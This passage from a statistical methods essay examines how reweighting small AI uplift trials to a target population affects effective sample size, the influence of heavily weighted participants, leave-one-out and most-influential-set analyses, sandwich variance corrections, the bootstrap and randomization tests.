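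If an analyst enters team members as separate rows, with five people per team sharing the team's weight equally, the formula gives 33.3 instead of 6.7. The formula treats the five rows from one team as separate results, although they repeat a single result. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, include this behavior among their five conditions for a good measure, saying that copying the whole set of weights M times should multiply the ESS by M. That condition makes sense for independent simulated draws, but it is wrong for teammates who share an outcome.

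If researchers score the members individually, the answer lies between the two figures. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two members of the same team. The variance of the weighted mean is then σ² times

(1 − ρ) × (sum of squared individual weights) + ρ × (sum of squared team weights).

With ρ = 0.3, this is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.066, which gives an ESS of about 15 people. Even if each of the 12 teams had unlimited people, the ESS could not exceed 1/(0.3 × 0.15), or about 22.

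### Outcomes

In general, ESS is the number of people drawn directly from the target population who would give an estimate with the same variance as the weighted sample. This number depends on the outcome. Elvira and colleagues trace the version based only on weights, as used in simulation, to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong, and they reconstruct the approximations that remove the outcome from the definition. One of these drops a term that measures whether people with large weights also have outcomes far from the target population's average. Kong and his co-authors acknowledged that nothing guarantees this term is negligible. Elvira and colleagues could not find a published derivation of the last step, and the only account they cite is a blog post that one of them wrote.

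In the running example the approximation could err by a factor of three. Suppose that 95% of degree-holders and 50% of other participants succeed at cell culture in the internet arm. These rates are invented, but they imply an overall success rate of 54%, close to the published 55.3%. The variance of the weighted success rate is

0.60² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 7 + 0.40² × 0.50 × 0.50 / 65 = 0.0031.

In the target population 77% would succeed, so the success rate in a random sample of k people from it would have a variance of 0.77 × 0.23 / k. This equals the variance of the weighted estimate when k is about 58, whereas Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 18.6. Most of the difference arises because the heavily weighted people nearly always succeed and so add little noise. The rest arises because the weights fix the share of degree-holders at exactly 60%, while that share would vary in a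 random sample from the target population.

Kish's formula can also overstate the ESS. Suppose the outcome rises linearly with the normally distributed covariate from the previous section, whose average is d standard deviations higher in the target than among the recruits. Squaring the weights puts most of the emphasis on people around x = 2d, which is d standard deviations above the target's average. Their outcomes therefore tend to lie far from the average outcome being estimated. If the covariate explains a fraction R² of the outcome's variance in the target, the true ESS in a large trial is Kish's figure divided by 1 + R²d². With d = 1 and 40 people, Kish's figure is 15. The true figure is 12 if R² is 0.2, and 7 if the covariate determines the outcome completely.

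Elvira and colleagues simulated this last case with samples of 4, 16 and 256. The formula overestimated the ESS at every size, and the gap widened as the shift grew. In a second simulation, the sampling and target distributions had the same mean but different spreads. When the sampling distribution was somewhat wider than the target, the true ESS for samples of 16 and 256 exceeded the sample size, which the formula's value can never do. A low ESS from the formula therefore doesn't prove that the estimate is poor.

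A small trial may also have too few successes to give a precise estimate, even when it isn't reweighted and its ESS is high. Elvira and colleagues give the example of a sample drawn directly from the target, where all the weights are equal and the ESS is the full sample size. As an event becomes rarer, the error in its estimated probability grows without limit relative to the true probability, but the ESS stays the same. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the unweighted arms have effective sample sizes of 76 and 77, but only five and four people completed the core sequence, which was the primary outcome. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction and a large increase.

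Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the person's outcome before applying the formula. For a yes-or-no outcome, this leaves only the successes in the calculation. If 4 of the 7 degree-holders and 36 of the other 65 participants succeeded at cell culture, the internet arm's ESS would be 10.4. For the core sequence it could not exceed 5, which is a useful warning. But the measure depends on how the analyst codes the outcome. If failure is coded as 1 and success as 0, the cell-culture figure becomes 8.2, although the estimated success rate is just as precise as before.

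### People missing from the sample

The formula can also give a high ESS because the people who should have large weights never entered the trial. In the earlier example of a 30-person arm, a profile makes up 10% of potential recruits and 30% of the target population, and the ESS depends on how many people with that profile happen to be in the arm.

| People with the profile | Weight share of each | ESS |
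|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 30 |
| 1 | 30% | 9.4 |
| 3 | 10% | 20.8 |
| 5 | 6% | 26.6 |

The ESS is highest for the arm that has no information about 30% of the target population. Nobody in that arm has the profile that would receive the large weight, so its 30 people have equal weights and the ESS is the full 30. Adding one person with that profile cuts the ESS by two-thirds, even though that person provides the arm's only evidence about the missing group.

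The same thing happens less visibly with continuous covariates. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that a sample of about exp(L) is both necessary and sufficient for a reliable reweighted estimate when the log-weights in the target population vary little around L. Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight w(x) across the target population.

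Chatterjee and Diaconis explain why smaller samples fail. The weights average 1 over the recruits, so no more than 1 recruit in 10 can have a weight above 10, and no more than 1 in 100 a weight above 100. If much of the target consists of people whose weights would be about 100, an arm of 20 will probably contain none of them. Normalization hides their absence, because the weights of the people present still add up to 100%. They show that for such samples, some yes-or-no characteristic is likely to be shared by everyone in the sample but missing from part of the target. The weighted estimate of its frequency will then probably be 100%, however low the true frequency is.

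For the shifted normal covariate, L is d²/2, and the log-weights in the target have a standard deviation of d. With a shift of 2 standard deviations, the required sample is about e², or 7 people, but varying the log-weight by one standard deviation in either direction gives a range of 1 to 55. With a shift of 3, the central figure is 90 and the range is about 4 to 1,800. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the tightest or most practical bounds, and the result is too coarse to show that an arm of 75 people is large enough. It is useful for a small trial because it explains why the calculated ESS can be reassuring when the sample is inadequate.

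The calculated ESS is too high when the sample lacks the people who would have the largest weights. With a shift of 2 and an arm of 75, the large-sample result exp(−d²) implies an ESS of 1.4, but Kish's formula gives about 9 if the recruits are spread out as a bell curve predicts. Chatterjee and Diaconis likewise consider the variance calculated from the sample itself an unreliable way to judge an importance-sampling estimate.

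The unnormalized weights give some evidence of the gap, since in this example they average about 0.78 when they should average 1. The check by Dahabreh and colleagues from the previous section compares the sum of the fitted inverse odds with the size of the target sample. It would show the shortfall, but only if the analyst runs it before normalizing the weights. For categorical covariates, a simpler precaution is to list the target profiles missing from each arm, with their shares of the target.

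### Wrong weights can have a higher ESS

Poorly specified weights often vary less than correct ones, because the model behind them doesn't capture how different the two populations are. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (Burman, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a large simulation comparing two ways of weighting a trial of 2,000 people with three covariates and a yes-or-no outcome. One used the usual logistic regression for the probability of being in the trial. The other used optimal transport, which matches the trial and target distributions directly, and then calibrated the weights so that chosen functions of the covariates had the same averages in both.

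They made the target increasingly unlike the trial and averaged the results over six scenarios. In four scenarios, the trial and target populations differed in spread or shape, and a logistic model without squared terms or interactions cannot represent those differences. The table compares estimates that combine each set of weights with an outcome model.

| | Calibrated weights | Logistic weights |
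|---|---|---|
| ESS, most similar to least similar target | 828 to 134 | 899 to 644 |
| Average bias, in percentage points | 0.08 to 0.78 | 1.1 to 5.2 |
| Share of 95% intervals containing the true effect | 93% to 95.5% throughout | 78% falling to 58% |

At every step, the logistic weights had the higher ESS but gave worse estimates. Their root mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, was 25% to 47% larger. The logistic weights were failing to correct for the growing difference between the populations, but their ESS barely reflected that difference. Burman and colleagues advise analysts never to report ESS alone.

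The setting differs greatly from an uplift trial. Even the lowest ESS, 134, is larger than either arm in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and only the control outcome needed transporting, because everyone in the target had received the treatment. The results therefore do not show that calibration would work as well with a few dozen people. In the same simulations, the calibration equations always had an adequate solution with 4 functions to match and at least 2,000 people, but they had none in 45% of configurations with 20 functions and 500 people. The lesson about ESS still applies to other methods, because any model that understates the difference between trial and target will produce weights that are too equal.

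It also appears in the running example, without any fitted model. Weights calculated from the pooled arms raise the internet arm's ESS from 18.6 to 27.3, but they leave degree-holders at 48% of that arm instead of 60%. Leaving the arm unweighted gives the highest possible ESS, 72, with degree-holders at 9.7%. A higher ESS may therefore mean that the weights adjust for less of the difference between the trial and the target.

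To detect this, the analyst should compare the weighted covariate averages with the target's. This comparison is of little use for covariates that the method balances by design. For example, weighting each arm separately always brings the weighted share of degree-holders to exactly 60%, however few there are. The analyst learns more by checking covariates, or combinations of them, that were not used in the weights.

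### Other diagnostics in small arms

The simplest alternative is the largest normalized weight, which is the largest share of an arm's estimate that any one person determines. If this share is m, the ESS must lie between 1/m and 1/m², because the squared weights add up to between m² and m. If the largest weight is 30%, for example, the ESS can be anywhere from 3.3 to 11.1. An analyst told that the ESS is about 10 might picture ten people with equal weights, even if one person has 30% of the weight.

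Another alternative uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. With normalized weights vᵢ, the entropy-based ESS is

exp(−Σ vᵢ ln vᵢ).

Martino and colleagues call this measure perplexity. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives it from the divergence that Chatterjee and Diaconis use. The measure equals the actual sample size divided by the exponential of the divergence between the weights and equal weights. The next table compares it with the other measures for the two arms of the running example and the arm of 30 in which one person represents 30% of the target.

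| | Internet arm | AI arm | Arm of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 74 | 30 |
| Largest weight share | 8.6% | 4.0% | 30% |
| 1 / largest share | 11.7 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
| Kish's ESS | 18.6 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
| Entropy-based ESS | 33.5 | 50.8 | 19.5 |

The order of the last three rows is the same for any set of weights. Entropy gives less emphasis to the largest weights than squaring does, and 1 divided by the largest share depends only on that share. All three measures satisfy the five conditions that Martino and colleagues propose, so those conditions can't be used to choose among them.

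The case for the entropy-based ESS is strongest when a few extremely large weights dominate the average squared weight. In the previous section's example, where the target has the same average as the recruits but twice their variance, Kish's ESS tends to zero as a fraction of the sample, while the entropy-based ESS tends to 86% of it. Both can be informative because, as *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* points out, the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error remains moderate. Most samples then give a reasonable answer, but a few give a terrible one. For a trial that will be run only once, the entropy-based figure may describe the typical result better, but it understates the risk of a bad one.

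For a few dozen people, the entropy-based figure seems too high to use alone. It is 19.5 in the arm of 30, even though the estimate for 30% of the target depends on one person. The variance calculation supports Kish's figure of 9.4 if outcomes are equally variable. The largest individual share of the weight is easier to interpret than either figure and needs no statistical assumptions, but it can miss a small group with moderately large weights. In the internet arm it is only 8.6%, although seven people together have 60% of the weight. Reporting the combined share of the five or ten largest weights would reveal this. Checking whether those people change the result requires outcome data, which can be used, for example, to recalculate the estimate with each person left out in turn.

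The Pareto tail diagnostic measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. Aki Vehtari, Andrew Gelman and Jonah Gabry helped develop it for Bayesian computing. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights. Its shape parameter, k, is higher when the tail declines more slowly. When k is below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance. When it is above about 0.7, analysts usually regard the estimate as unreliable. The diagnostic can indicate a risk of large weights that the sample does not yet contain, which neither the ESS nor the largest share can do.

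The diagnostic needs many more weights than an uplift trial provides. Hong and colleagues used the underlying method, Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, to compare their Bayesian models. Their weights belonged to simulated draws rather than participants. Their settings produced 4,000 draws, of which the usual rule for tail size (the smaller of 20% of the sample and three times its square root) would use about 190. In an arm of 75 participants, the same rule leaves 15 weights. The standard error of k is then roughly (1 + k)/√15, or about 0.4 when k is 0.5, so the estimate could not distinguish a harmless tail from a seriously harmful one.

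When covariates are categorical, the weights may have no tail to fit. In the internet arm of the running example, seven of the 15 largest weights are 6.17 and the other eight are 0.44. This pattern comes from the choice of one yes-or-no covariate and doesn't indicate how large an unrecruited person's weight might have been.

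## How a few participants can decide the estimate

The weights show which participants could decide an estimate, but whether those people do decide it depends on who succeeded.

### Influence on a weighted success rate

A participant's influence on an arm's weighted success rate is

influence = vᵢ × (Yᵢ − M),

where vᵢ is the person's normalized weight, Yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and M is the arm's weighted success rate. Successes have positive influence and failures negative, and the influences in an arm add up to zero. Dropping a person changes M by roughly the influence with its sign reversed. If the other weights simply expand to fill the gap, the exact change is the influence divided by (1 − vᵢ), again with the sign reversed. The correction is negligible for a weight of 1%, but for a weight of 30% the change is about 1.4 times the influence.

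When half of an arm succeeds, everyone with the same weight has the same amount of influence. When success is rare, a success lies much further from the average than a failure does, so it has more influence at the same weight. In the internet arm of the running example, five people completed the core sequence, the trial's primary outcome. Suppose one of them is a degree-holder. The weighted completion rate is then 11.0%. That person has an influence of 8.6 × 0.89, or 7.6 percentage points, and accounts for 78% of the completion rate. The six degree-holders who didn't complete the sequence have the same weight, but each has an influence of only −0.9 points. Kish's effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it is 18.6 whoever completed the sequence.

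### Bounds for the primary outcome

Hong and colleagues do not report which of the five internet completers and four AI completers have degrees. Each internet completer adds 8.57 points to the weighted rate if they have a degree and 0.62 points if they don't, a difference of about 8 points. In the AI arm the figures are 4.00 and 0.68, a difference of 3.3 points. The table gives the transported difference (AI minus internet, in percentage points) for every possible combination of completers with and without degrees.

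| Internet completers with degrees | No AI completers with degrees | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | +3.0 | +6.3 | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| 1 | −8.3 | −5.0 | −1.7 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| 2 | −16.3 | −13.0 | −9.6 | −6.3 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −24.2 | −20.9 | −17.6 | −14.3 | −10.9 |
| 4 | −32.2 | −28.9 | −25.5 | −22.2 | −18.9 |
| 5 | −40.1 | −36.8 | −33.5 | −30.2 | −26.9 |

The unweighted difference is −1.4 points. After reweighting, it could be any value in the table, from about −40 to +13. The internet arm accounts for three-quarters of that range because its degree-holders have the larger weights.

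These arithmetic bounds show which values the published counts allow. They don't show how likely each value is, and they leave out sampling error. The lower rows are improbable unless having a degree makes completion much more likely. If completion were unrelated to education, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five internet completers had a degree, a 34% chance that one did, and a 7% chance that two or more did. But even the first two rows range from −8.3 to +12.9, and the sign depends on the education of one or two people.

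The bounds also assume that education is known for every completer. The published results for the 64 people in each arm who kept attending also imply five completers in one arm and four in the other, so all nine belong to that group. Only one person per arm in that group preferred not to give their education. If those two people were completers and the analyst left them out, the range would widen only slightly, to between −41 and +14. A table of completion by arm and education, with eight counts, would replace the range with a single number.

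### Leaving out one participant at a time

An analyst who has the individual records doesn't need bounds, and can instead measure how much the estimate depends on each person. The procedure is called leave-one-out analysis:

1. Calculate the transported estimate from everyone.
2. Remove one participant, or one whole team if the trial assigned teams.
3. Recompute all the weights from the remaining data, refitting any model that produced them.
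4. Recompute the success rate in both arms and the difference between them.
5. Put the participant back and repeat for everyone else.
6. Report the lowest and highest estimates and the profiles of the people whose removal produced them.

For the primary outcome, suppose that exactly one completer in each arm has a degree. The full estimate is then −5.0 points.

| Person left out | Internet arm | AI arm | Difference |
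|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.0% | 6.0% | −5.0 |
| Internet degree-holder who completed | 2.5% | 6.0% | +3.6 |
| Internet degree-holder who did not | 12.5% | 6.0% | −6.4 |
| Internet completer without a degree | 10.4% | 6.0% | −4.4 |
| AI degree-holder who completed | 11.0% | 2.0% | −9.0 |
| AI degree-holder who did not | 11.0% | 6.3% | −4.7 |

Only one of the 146 participants reverses the sign of the estimate when omitted. Leaving that person out makes AI access appear to help the target population rather than harm it.

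Step 3 is necessary because the weights are meant to make the arm resemble the target. After a deletion the old weights no longer do that, even if they are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose two people in an arm of 30 have a profile that makes up 30% of the target, so each has 15% of the weight. One of them succeeded and the other failed, and 7 of the other 28 participants succeeded. The weighted success rate is 32.5%. With rescaled weights, dropping the person who failed raises the rate to 38.2%, and dropping the one who succeeded lowers it to 20.6%. With recomputed weights, the remaining person gets the full 30%, and the rates are 47.5% and 17.5%. Rescaling therefore gives a range of 17.6 percentage points instead of 30, an understatement of more than 40%.

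The error is worse when only one person has the profile. Rescaling the weights still produces an estimate, but only for the other 70% of the target. Recomputing them exposes the problem, because the calculation fails when nobody is left with the profile. The analyst should record that failure as a result.

Other weighting methods also require recomputing the weights when a participant is removed. In *One-step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates*, Chattopadhyay, Cohn and Zubizarreta (2022) choose the least variable weights that bring each arm's covariate averages within a set tolerance of the target's. Removing one person can change everyone else's weight in that arm, or leave no set of weights that meets the tolerance. If a participation model is fitted to both arms together, removing someone from one arm also changes the weights in the other.

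When successes are rare, leave-one-out analysis may not show how much the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted people. Suppose none of the seven internet degree-holders, who have the largest weights in the trial, completed the sequence. Dropping any one of them and recomputing the weights leaves the internet arm's rate at 3.1%, because the rate among the other six is still zero. But if one of the seven had completed it, the arm's rate would have been 11.6%. An analyst should therefore also change each heavily weighted person's outcome, one at a time, and see how far the estimate moves. In a trial with few successes, this check is often more informative than dropping people.

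### The smallest set of people that reverses a result

Leaving out one participant at a time can also miss a group whose members have a large effect only when removed together. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the smallest set of observations whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion, whether by changing the sign, losing statistical significance, or producing a significant result in the opposite direction. Trying every set is usually impossible. With 400 observations there are over a billion sets of four, and analyzing them all at one second each would take more than 33 years.

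Their method approximates the search. It attaches a multiplier to each observation, 1 if the observation stays and 0 if it goes, and calculates how fast the result changes as each multiplier moves away from 1. For a weighted mean with fixed weights, that rate is the influence defined above. The analyst sorts the observations by influence and, starting with those whose removal would most weaken the conclusion, adds observations to a set until their predicted combined effect is large enough to reverse it. The analyst then removes that set and reruns the original analysis. If the conclusion reverses, that finding is exact, because the approximation was used only to choose which observations to remove.

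The applications come from economics and involve much larger samples than any uplift trial. In a randomized trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households, access to loans changed household business profit by an estimated −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. Removing a single household changed the estimate to 0.4. This change of sign is not very surprising, because the original estimate was well within its margin of error. It is more surprising that removing only 15 households produced a significant gain of 7.03 dollars.

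Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. An earlier study had found improvements on seven self-reported health measures, most with p values well below 0.01, which makes these results harder to dismiss as noise. Broderick and colleagues could reverse the sign of most of these effects by removing about 0.5% of the sample, or roughly 100 people out of 22,000. For one measure, removing 10 people eliminated statistical significance, though this lowered the estimate by less than a fifth, and reversing its sign required removing 73 people. Some other results in their applications survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

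Large trials are vulnerable because the effect of removing a fixed share of participants does not shrink as the sample grows, while the standard error does. If participants' influences on the estimate follow a bell curve, removing the 1% whose loss most weakens the result shifts the estimate by about 0.027 × √N standard errors, where N is the sample size. With 22,000 people, that is about 4 standard errors, enough to overturn most significant results. In an unweighted trial of 146 people, 1% is one or two participants, and even removing the seven whose loss most weakens the result shifts the estimate by only about 1.2 standard errors. The 1% benchmark therefore means little for a small uplift trial, and it is better to count the number of people removed.

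Weighting sharply lowers the number of participants an analyst would have to remove to reverse the result. Suppose that in the running example's internet arm, 4 of the 7 degree-holders and 36 of the other 65 participants succeeded at cell culture. In the AI arm, suppose 10 of the 15 degree-holders and 41 of the other 59 participants did. These splits are invented, but they give overall rates close to the published ones. Without weights, the AI arm leads by 13.4 percentage points, and reversing that lead requires removing 14 people. With weights, it leads by 11.4 points, and removing two internet-arm degree-holders who failed is enough to reverse the lead, because that arm's weighted success rate rises from 56.4% to 70.2%, above the AI arm's 67.8%.

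The approximation would have missed this reversal. Even if the influences allow for recomputed weights, it predicts an effect of 4.9 points for each of the two people, which suggests that reversing the result takes three removals. The second removal has a larger effect than the first because each removal increases the weight on the remaining degree-holders. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) points out that the approximation works best when the removed data are a small part of the whole. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines cases in which such methods underestimate sensitivity. Rerunning the analysis can confirm a reversal the approximation finds, but finding none doesn't rule one out.

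In a small trial, the analyst can usually do an exact search instead. The 146 participants in the running example fall into only eight groups by arm, education and outcome, and members of the same group are interchangeable, so a computer can check every combination of removals almost instantly. With more covariates, the analyst can still rerun the analysis with each of the 10,585 possible pairs of participants removed.

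### Why influence is not error

An analyst who has found the two people whose removal reverses a result may still not know what to do about them. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) observes that existing methods measure how much a result changes but give little guidance on how to interpret the change. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) argues that a reversal after a handful of removals needs careful assessment, and traces one well-known case, a study of cash transfers in Mexico, to a few extreme outcome values. A yes-or-no outcome can't have such extreme values, because nobody can be more than one unit from the average, so an unusually large influence in such a trial has to come from the weight.

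A few participants can have a large influence on the estimate even when nothing is wrong with the data. Broderick and colleagues show that a correct model with no outliers can still be sensitive to a few data points if the effect is small relative to the noise. They recommend keeping sensitive results but treating them as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations.

Keeping influential people is even more important for a transported estimate, because they may be the only evidence about part of the target population. Dropping them can make the estimate steadier, but only because it then describes a different population. For example, the seven degree-holders in the internet control arm are the trial's only evidence of how well degree-holders manage without AI.

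This reply justifies keeping such people in the analysis, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. One success from the only relevant participant is consistent with almost any success rate for people like them, even if that participant carries 30% of the weight. Broderick and colleagues' advice is also a problem for a transported estimate, because the purpose of such an estimate is to apply a result to a different population. The most defensible course is to keep the person in the main estimate and publish the leave-one-out range beside it.

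### What follow-up can settle

The records of a heavily weighted person sometimes contain a mistake, and checking them takes little work when there are only a few such people. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) lists contamination and duplicated records among the problems that an influence analysis can reveal. In an uplift trial, education is an obvious thing to check. If one of the seven internet degree-holders turned out to have no degree, that person's weight would fall from 8.6% to 0.6%, and the weights of the other six would rise to 10% each.

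Follow-up can also show whether participants received the condition they were assigned. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet arm admitted to using AI tools at least once during the study, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change the trial's conclusions, but that analysis was unweighted, so each of them counted for about 1.3% of the arm. If one were a degree-holder, that person would count for 8.6% of the reweighted arm. In the AI arm, two people withdrew within 48 hours without using the models. They still belong in the analysis because uplift is the effect of having access, but a heavily weighted person who hardly used the AI provides little evidence of how much it helps people who do.

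The records can also show how close a participant came to succeeding. Hong and colleagues kept chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks, and they divided each of the later tasks into steps. A degree-holder who stalled at the last step and one who never started both count as failures, but knowing which happened helps a reader judge how easily that person could have succeeded.

Only more participants with the same profile can show whether one person's result would hold for others like them. Follow-up can't show what that person would have done in the other arm. Testing them again under the other condition doesn't help much, because after eight weeks in a laboratory they are no longer novices. Interviews can't separate skill from luck in a single success either. The same limits apply to a team that carries 25% of an arm's weight. Its notes may show that one member did most of the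 work, which would be a reason to question how the analyst described the team's experience, but the team still provides only one result.

Analysts introduce a new bias if they check only the participants who weaken the result they expected. Most records contain some irregularity, so the analysts will find reasons to exclude some of these people. *Finding Most Influential Sets* warns that someone could steer an estimate by using influence scores to choose which records to remove. Uplift researchers can guard against this by listing the most heavily weighted people in each arm, checking their records and settling any exclusions before seeing who succeeded.

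## Standard errors and confidence intervals under unequal weights

Readers should be able to tell from a confidence interval when an estimate depends on a few people. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The standard error is calculated from the data and approximates how much the result would vary if researchers repeated the trial. The interval's coverage is the share of repeated trials in which it contains the true value. With a few heavily weighted participants, coverage is often well below 95%, because the standard error depends on the same few outcomes as the estimate.

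### The sandwich estimator

Most software for weighted data reports a sandwich variance. The name comes from its matrix form, in which one term sits between two copies of another. For the weighted success rate M of one arm, it reduces to

V = Σ vᵢ²(Yᵢ − M)²,

where vᵢ is a participant's normalized weight and Yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Unlike Kish's formula, it doesn't assume that all outcomes are equally variable. It uses each person's squared residual, (Yᵢ − M)², as a guess at the variance of that person's outcome.

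This guess is poor for a heavily weighted person, whose own outcome makes up much of M. If m is the weighted success rate of everyone else in the arm, then M = vᵢYᵢ + (1 − vᵢ)m, and so

Yᵢ − M = (1 − vᵢ)(Yᵢ − m).

If one person has 30% of an arm's weight, their residual is 30% smaller than their distance from the weighted mean of the others in the arm, and their squared residual is 51% smaller than the square of that distance.

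In the Los Alamos pilot, three of five AI users and one of five controls succeeded. If one of the three successful AI users counted 16 times as much as anyone else in the trial, that person would have 80% of the AI arm's weight. The arm's weighted success rate, M, would be 90%, and the estimated uplift would rise from 40 percentage points to 70. Half of the other four AI users succeeded, so the dominant person's outcome is 50 points from their average, but the sandwich formula uses its distance from M, which is only 10 points. The resulting 95% margin is ±40 points. The uplift would look clearly significant, although the trial had ten participants and the AI arm's rate would depend mostly on one of them.

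The understatement is smaller in less extreme arms. If everyone has the same chance of success, the sandwich variance averages

1 − 2(Σvᵢ³ / Σvᵢ²) + Σvᵢ²

times the true variance. This is 59% for an arm of 30 people in which one has 30% of the weight and the others share the rest equally. It is 89% for the internet arm of the running example.

The margin of error is even less reliable when all the heavily weighted people have the same outcome. Suppose again that none of the five people who completed the core sequence in the internet arm has a degree, which gives a weighted completion rate of 3.1%. All seven degree-holders failed, so each is only 3.1 points from the average and adds little to the margin of error despite a large weight. The margin is ±3.0 points, for an interval of about 0% to 6%. But an exact binomial interval for zero successes out of seven extends to 41%. If 41% of degree-holders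 in the target population could complete the sequence, the population's completion rate would be about 28%.

### Corrections for small samples

The simplest corrections enlarge the residuals that the weighting has shrunk. They use each participant's leverage, which is how much the fitted value moves when that person's outcome changes by one unit. For a weighted mean, leverage is the normalized weight vᵢ. Dividing each squared residual by (1 − vᵢ) corrects part of the shrinkage. Dividing by (1 − vᵢ)² corrects all of it, because the squared residual then becomes (Yᵢ − m)², where m is the weighted mean of everyone else.

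| Squared residual | Reweighted pilot, 95% margin | Arm of 30, average variance as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | ±40 points | 59% |
| Divided by (1 − vᵢ) | ±54 points | 78% |
| Divided by (1 − vᵢ)² | ±91 points | 105% |

In 2001, the statisticians Michael Fay and Barry Graubard proposed a correction for a wide class of sandwich estimators. For a single weighted mean, it divides each squared residual by (1 − vᵢ), with vᵢ capped at 0.75 so that no squared residual grows more than fourfold. In the arm of 30, the corrected variance estimate would still be about 22% too low on average.

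Dividing by (1 − vᵢ)² is almost the same as using the jackknife, which estimates the variance by leaving out each participant in turn and adding up the squared changes in the estimate. The analyst can also recompute the weights after each omission, as in leave-one-out analysis. With the invented cell-culture results from the previous section, recomputing the weights raises the margin on the transported estimate from ±27 points to about ±31.

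Even a variance estimate that is right on average may be far off in a given trial if it depends on a few people. A t-distribution allows for this by using a multiplier larger than 1.96, and Satterthwaite's method chooses its degrees of freedom. Suppose group g has share s_g of an arm's weight and m_g members, and outcomes are equally variable. The group contributes c_g = s_g²/m_g to the variance, and the approximate degrees of freedom are

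(Σ c_g)² / Σ [c_g² / (m_g − 1)].

For the internet arm, this gives 6.6 degrees of freedom, because nearly all of the variance comes from seven people. Choosing the t-distribution from the arm's 72 participants or its ESS of 18.6 would make the interval too narrow. For the difference between the arms, the formula gives 13.5 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of about 2.15, which widens the ±27-point margin to about ±30. Satterthwaite's method assumes normally distributed outcomes, so it is only a rough guide when outcomes are recorded as success or failure.

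None of these corrections helps much when the seven degree-holders all fail. Dividing by (1 − vᵢ)² raises the internet arm's margin only from 2.96 to 3.04 points, because it doesn't correct for what makes the residuals small in this case. A separate exact interval for the heavily weighted group is more informative. The corrections also treat the weights as fixed. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials*, a practical guide, reported that no closed formula yet combined a small-sample correction with an allowance for estimated weights, and that the bootstrap might be necessary until one did.

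### The bootstrap

To bootstrap a trial, an analyst draws participants at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, calculates the estimate, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The spread of the estimates gives a standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a percentile interval. In a randomized trial, the analyst should resample each arm separately to keep the arm sizes fixed. If the trial assigned teams, the analyst should draw whole teams.

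In an arm of 40, a resample omits any given person with probability (39/40)⁴⁰, or 36%, includes them once with probability 37%, and includes them more than once with probability 26%. Suppose the person succeeded and has 30% of the weight, while 10 of the other 39 succeeded. If the analyst keeps the original weights, the resamples without that person give success rates around 26%, and those that include the person once give rates around 48%. A plot of the estimates will clearly show two humps with few estimates between them, a distribution that a standard error describes badly.

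Keeping the original weights in each resample also departs from the estimation procedure, which in the running example always gives degree-holders 60% of the weight in each arm. A resample of the internet arm typically contains between 3 and 12 degree-holders, so with the original weights their share of the weight would range from 38% to 74%. The analyst should therefore recompute the weights in every resample, which includes refitting any participation model.

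Estimating the weights makes the estimate more precise in large samples, so sandwich formulas that account for this usually give a smaller variance. In a small arm, this can make an interval that is already too narrow even narrower. If everyone in the internet arm has the same chance of success, the ordinary sandwich variance averages 89% of the true variance, as above, and the version that accounts for estimated weights averages 86%. The bootstrap with recomputed weights averages 101%, because degree-holders get very large weights in resamples that contain few of them, and the extra variation makes up for the shortfall.

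Some resamples may contain nobody with one of the target's profiles. This happens in 0.06% of resamples of the internet arm, 4% when 3 of 30 people have the profile, and 36% when only one does. Discarding such resamples is reasonable if they are very rare, but otherwise it removes the cases that show how fragile the estimate is. In the arm of 40, every remaining resample includes the person who has 30% of the weight and succeeded, so the distribution of estimates has one hump instead of two and the interval runs from about 38% to 58%. But if people with that profile nearly always failed, the target's success rate would be only about 18%.

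Resampling within each profile prevents empty profiles, but it understates the variance because it multiplies each profile's contribution by (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of people with that profile. The contribution is 14% too small for seven people, 50% too small for two, and missing entirely for one. The analyst could instead merge the rare profile with a similar one, using a rule fixed in advance and applied to the original data and every resample. Merging requires assuming that the two groups respond alike. With either method, the analyst should report how many resamples failed. A high failure rate means that the trial has too few people with the profile, which no resampling method can fix.

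The bootstrap cannot produce outcomes that the sample lacks. If all seven degree-holders failed, they fail in every resample, and the percentile interval for the core sequence runs from about 1% to 6%, similar to the sandwich interval.

### Randomization tests

A randomization test does not require an estimate of the variance. It uses the fact that the researchers assigned participants to arms at random:

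1. Calculate the weighted difference between the arms.
2. Keep every participant's outcome, covariates and weight fixed, and reassign the arms in the same way as the trial did.
3. Recalculate the weighted difference with the new arms.
4. Repeat for every possible assignment, or for a large random selection of them.
5. Report the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

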